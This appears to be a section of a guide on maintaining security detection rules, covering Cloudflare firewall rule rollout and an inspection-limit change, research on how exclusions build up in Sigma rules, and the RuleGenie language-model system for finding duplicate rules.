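According to Cloudflare's *Changelog* for its web application firewall, a new rule for a vulnerability in the file-transfer program Monsta FTP first logged matching requests and later blocked them. In late 2025, an emergency rule for a flaw that let attackers run their own code through React, a widely used tool for building websites, went straight to blocking. Blocking at once makes sense when waiting is expected to do more damage than false alarms.

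On 5 December 2025, as part of its response to the React flaw, Cloudflare tried to increase the amount of each request that its firewall inspects to 1 MB for all customers. The previous limit was 128 KB on enterprise plans and lower on others. React requests can be as large as 1 MB by default, so an attack could have been hidden beyond the old limit. But the increase caused a surge of false positives in existing rules and affected customers' traffic, so Cloudflare restored the old limit for enterprise customers and let paying customers request the higher one.

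The existing rules could produce more false alarms even though they hadn't changed. At 1 MB, the firewall searches up to eight times as much of a large request as at 128 KB, which gives a short pattern many more chances to match harmless text. A confidence figure calibrated under the old limit would no longer have been valid. Teams should therefore also use observation mode when they change the detection engine or the format of its data, and compare the existing rules' alerts before and after.

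### Retiring rules and exclusions

Old rules need attention too, partly because teams keep adding exclusions to them. An exclusion makes a rule ignore certain activity, such as that of a backup program that keeps triggering it. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined 8,234 revisions to the public Sigma collection over nine years. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in place after three years.

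These counts are approximate because they come from an automatic method that was right in 83% of the cases one of the researchers could judge by hand. The imbalance is large enough that this hardly matters. A likely reason for the imbalance is that people review a rule when it raises false alarms and add an exclusion to stop them, but nobody is responsible for removing the exclusion later.

One Sigma rule detects programs that load a Windows library for handling backup copies of files, as ransomware does before encrypting a disk. In October 2022, its maintainers excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders and left a comment telling users to replace this exclusion with the exact programs they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later, so the rule missed any program in those folders unless users edited it.

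Software can list exclusions and sort them by risk. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting with broad exclusions that an attacker can satisfy without special privileges, which make up 12.3% of the file-path exclusions they studied. Narrow exclusions for files in protected folders, another 18.4%, can usually stay. An engineer still has to say whether the organisation uses the excluded program. An expiry date on each new exclusion would give someone a reason to check this. Expiry dates may become more important if models that tune noisy rules add exclusions faster than people did.

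Upkeep also includes dealing with duplicate rules. *RuleGenie* (Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for duplicates and recommends to an analyst what to do with them. For each rule, it finds the five most similar ones by comparing numerical representations of their text. A language model then scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 100. If the score is at least 75, the model also compares the two rules' coverage, speed and likely false alarms. It recommends keeping the better rule, merging the two or keeping both. For example, a rule that detects an unusual number of server deletions on AWS may be unnecessary if another rule detects them on all cloud providers.

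The researchers tested RuleGenie on public Sigma rules and on rules for Splunk, a SIEM product. Analysts judged whether its recommendations were correct:

| Rules | Language model | Recommendations judged correct | Redundant rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Sigma rules | GPT-4o | 89% | 97% |
| New Sigma rules | Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 91% |
| New Splunk rules | GPT-4o | 67% | 100% |
| New Splunk rules | Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | 89% |
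| Existing Sigma rules | Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 85% |
| Existing Splunk rules | Qwen2.5-14B | 73% | 80% |

The Sigma results may be too favourable because Shukla and colleagues also used Sigma rules to choose the system's settings. When they tested those settings, precision was 82% and recall was 73% at the chosen threshold. Both are well below the main results, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The system compares the text of the rules without running them, so it can't confirm that two rules catch the same events.

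With the earlier values of $L$ and $c$ and a perfect reviewer, checking a recommendation about an existing Splunk rule would prevent an expected loss of about 1,370, well above the 600 it costs. For an existing Sigma rule, the check would prevent an expected loss of only about 265. But deleting the only rule that catches an attack could cause a loss far greater than 5,000. An analyst could first silence the alerts from a rule that seems redundant, keep recording its matches, and delete it only if the remaining rule catches the same events.
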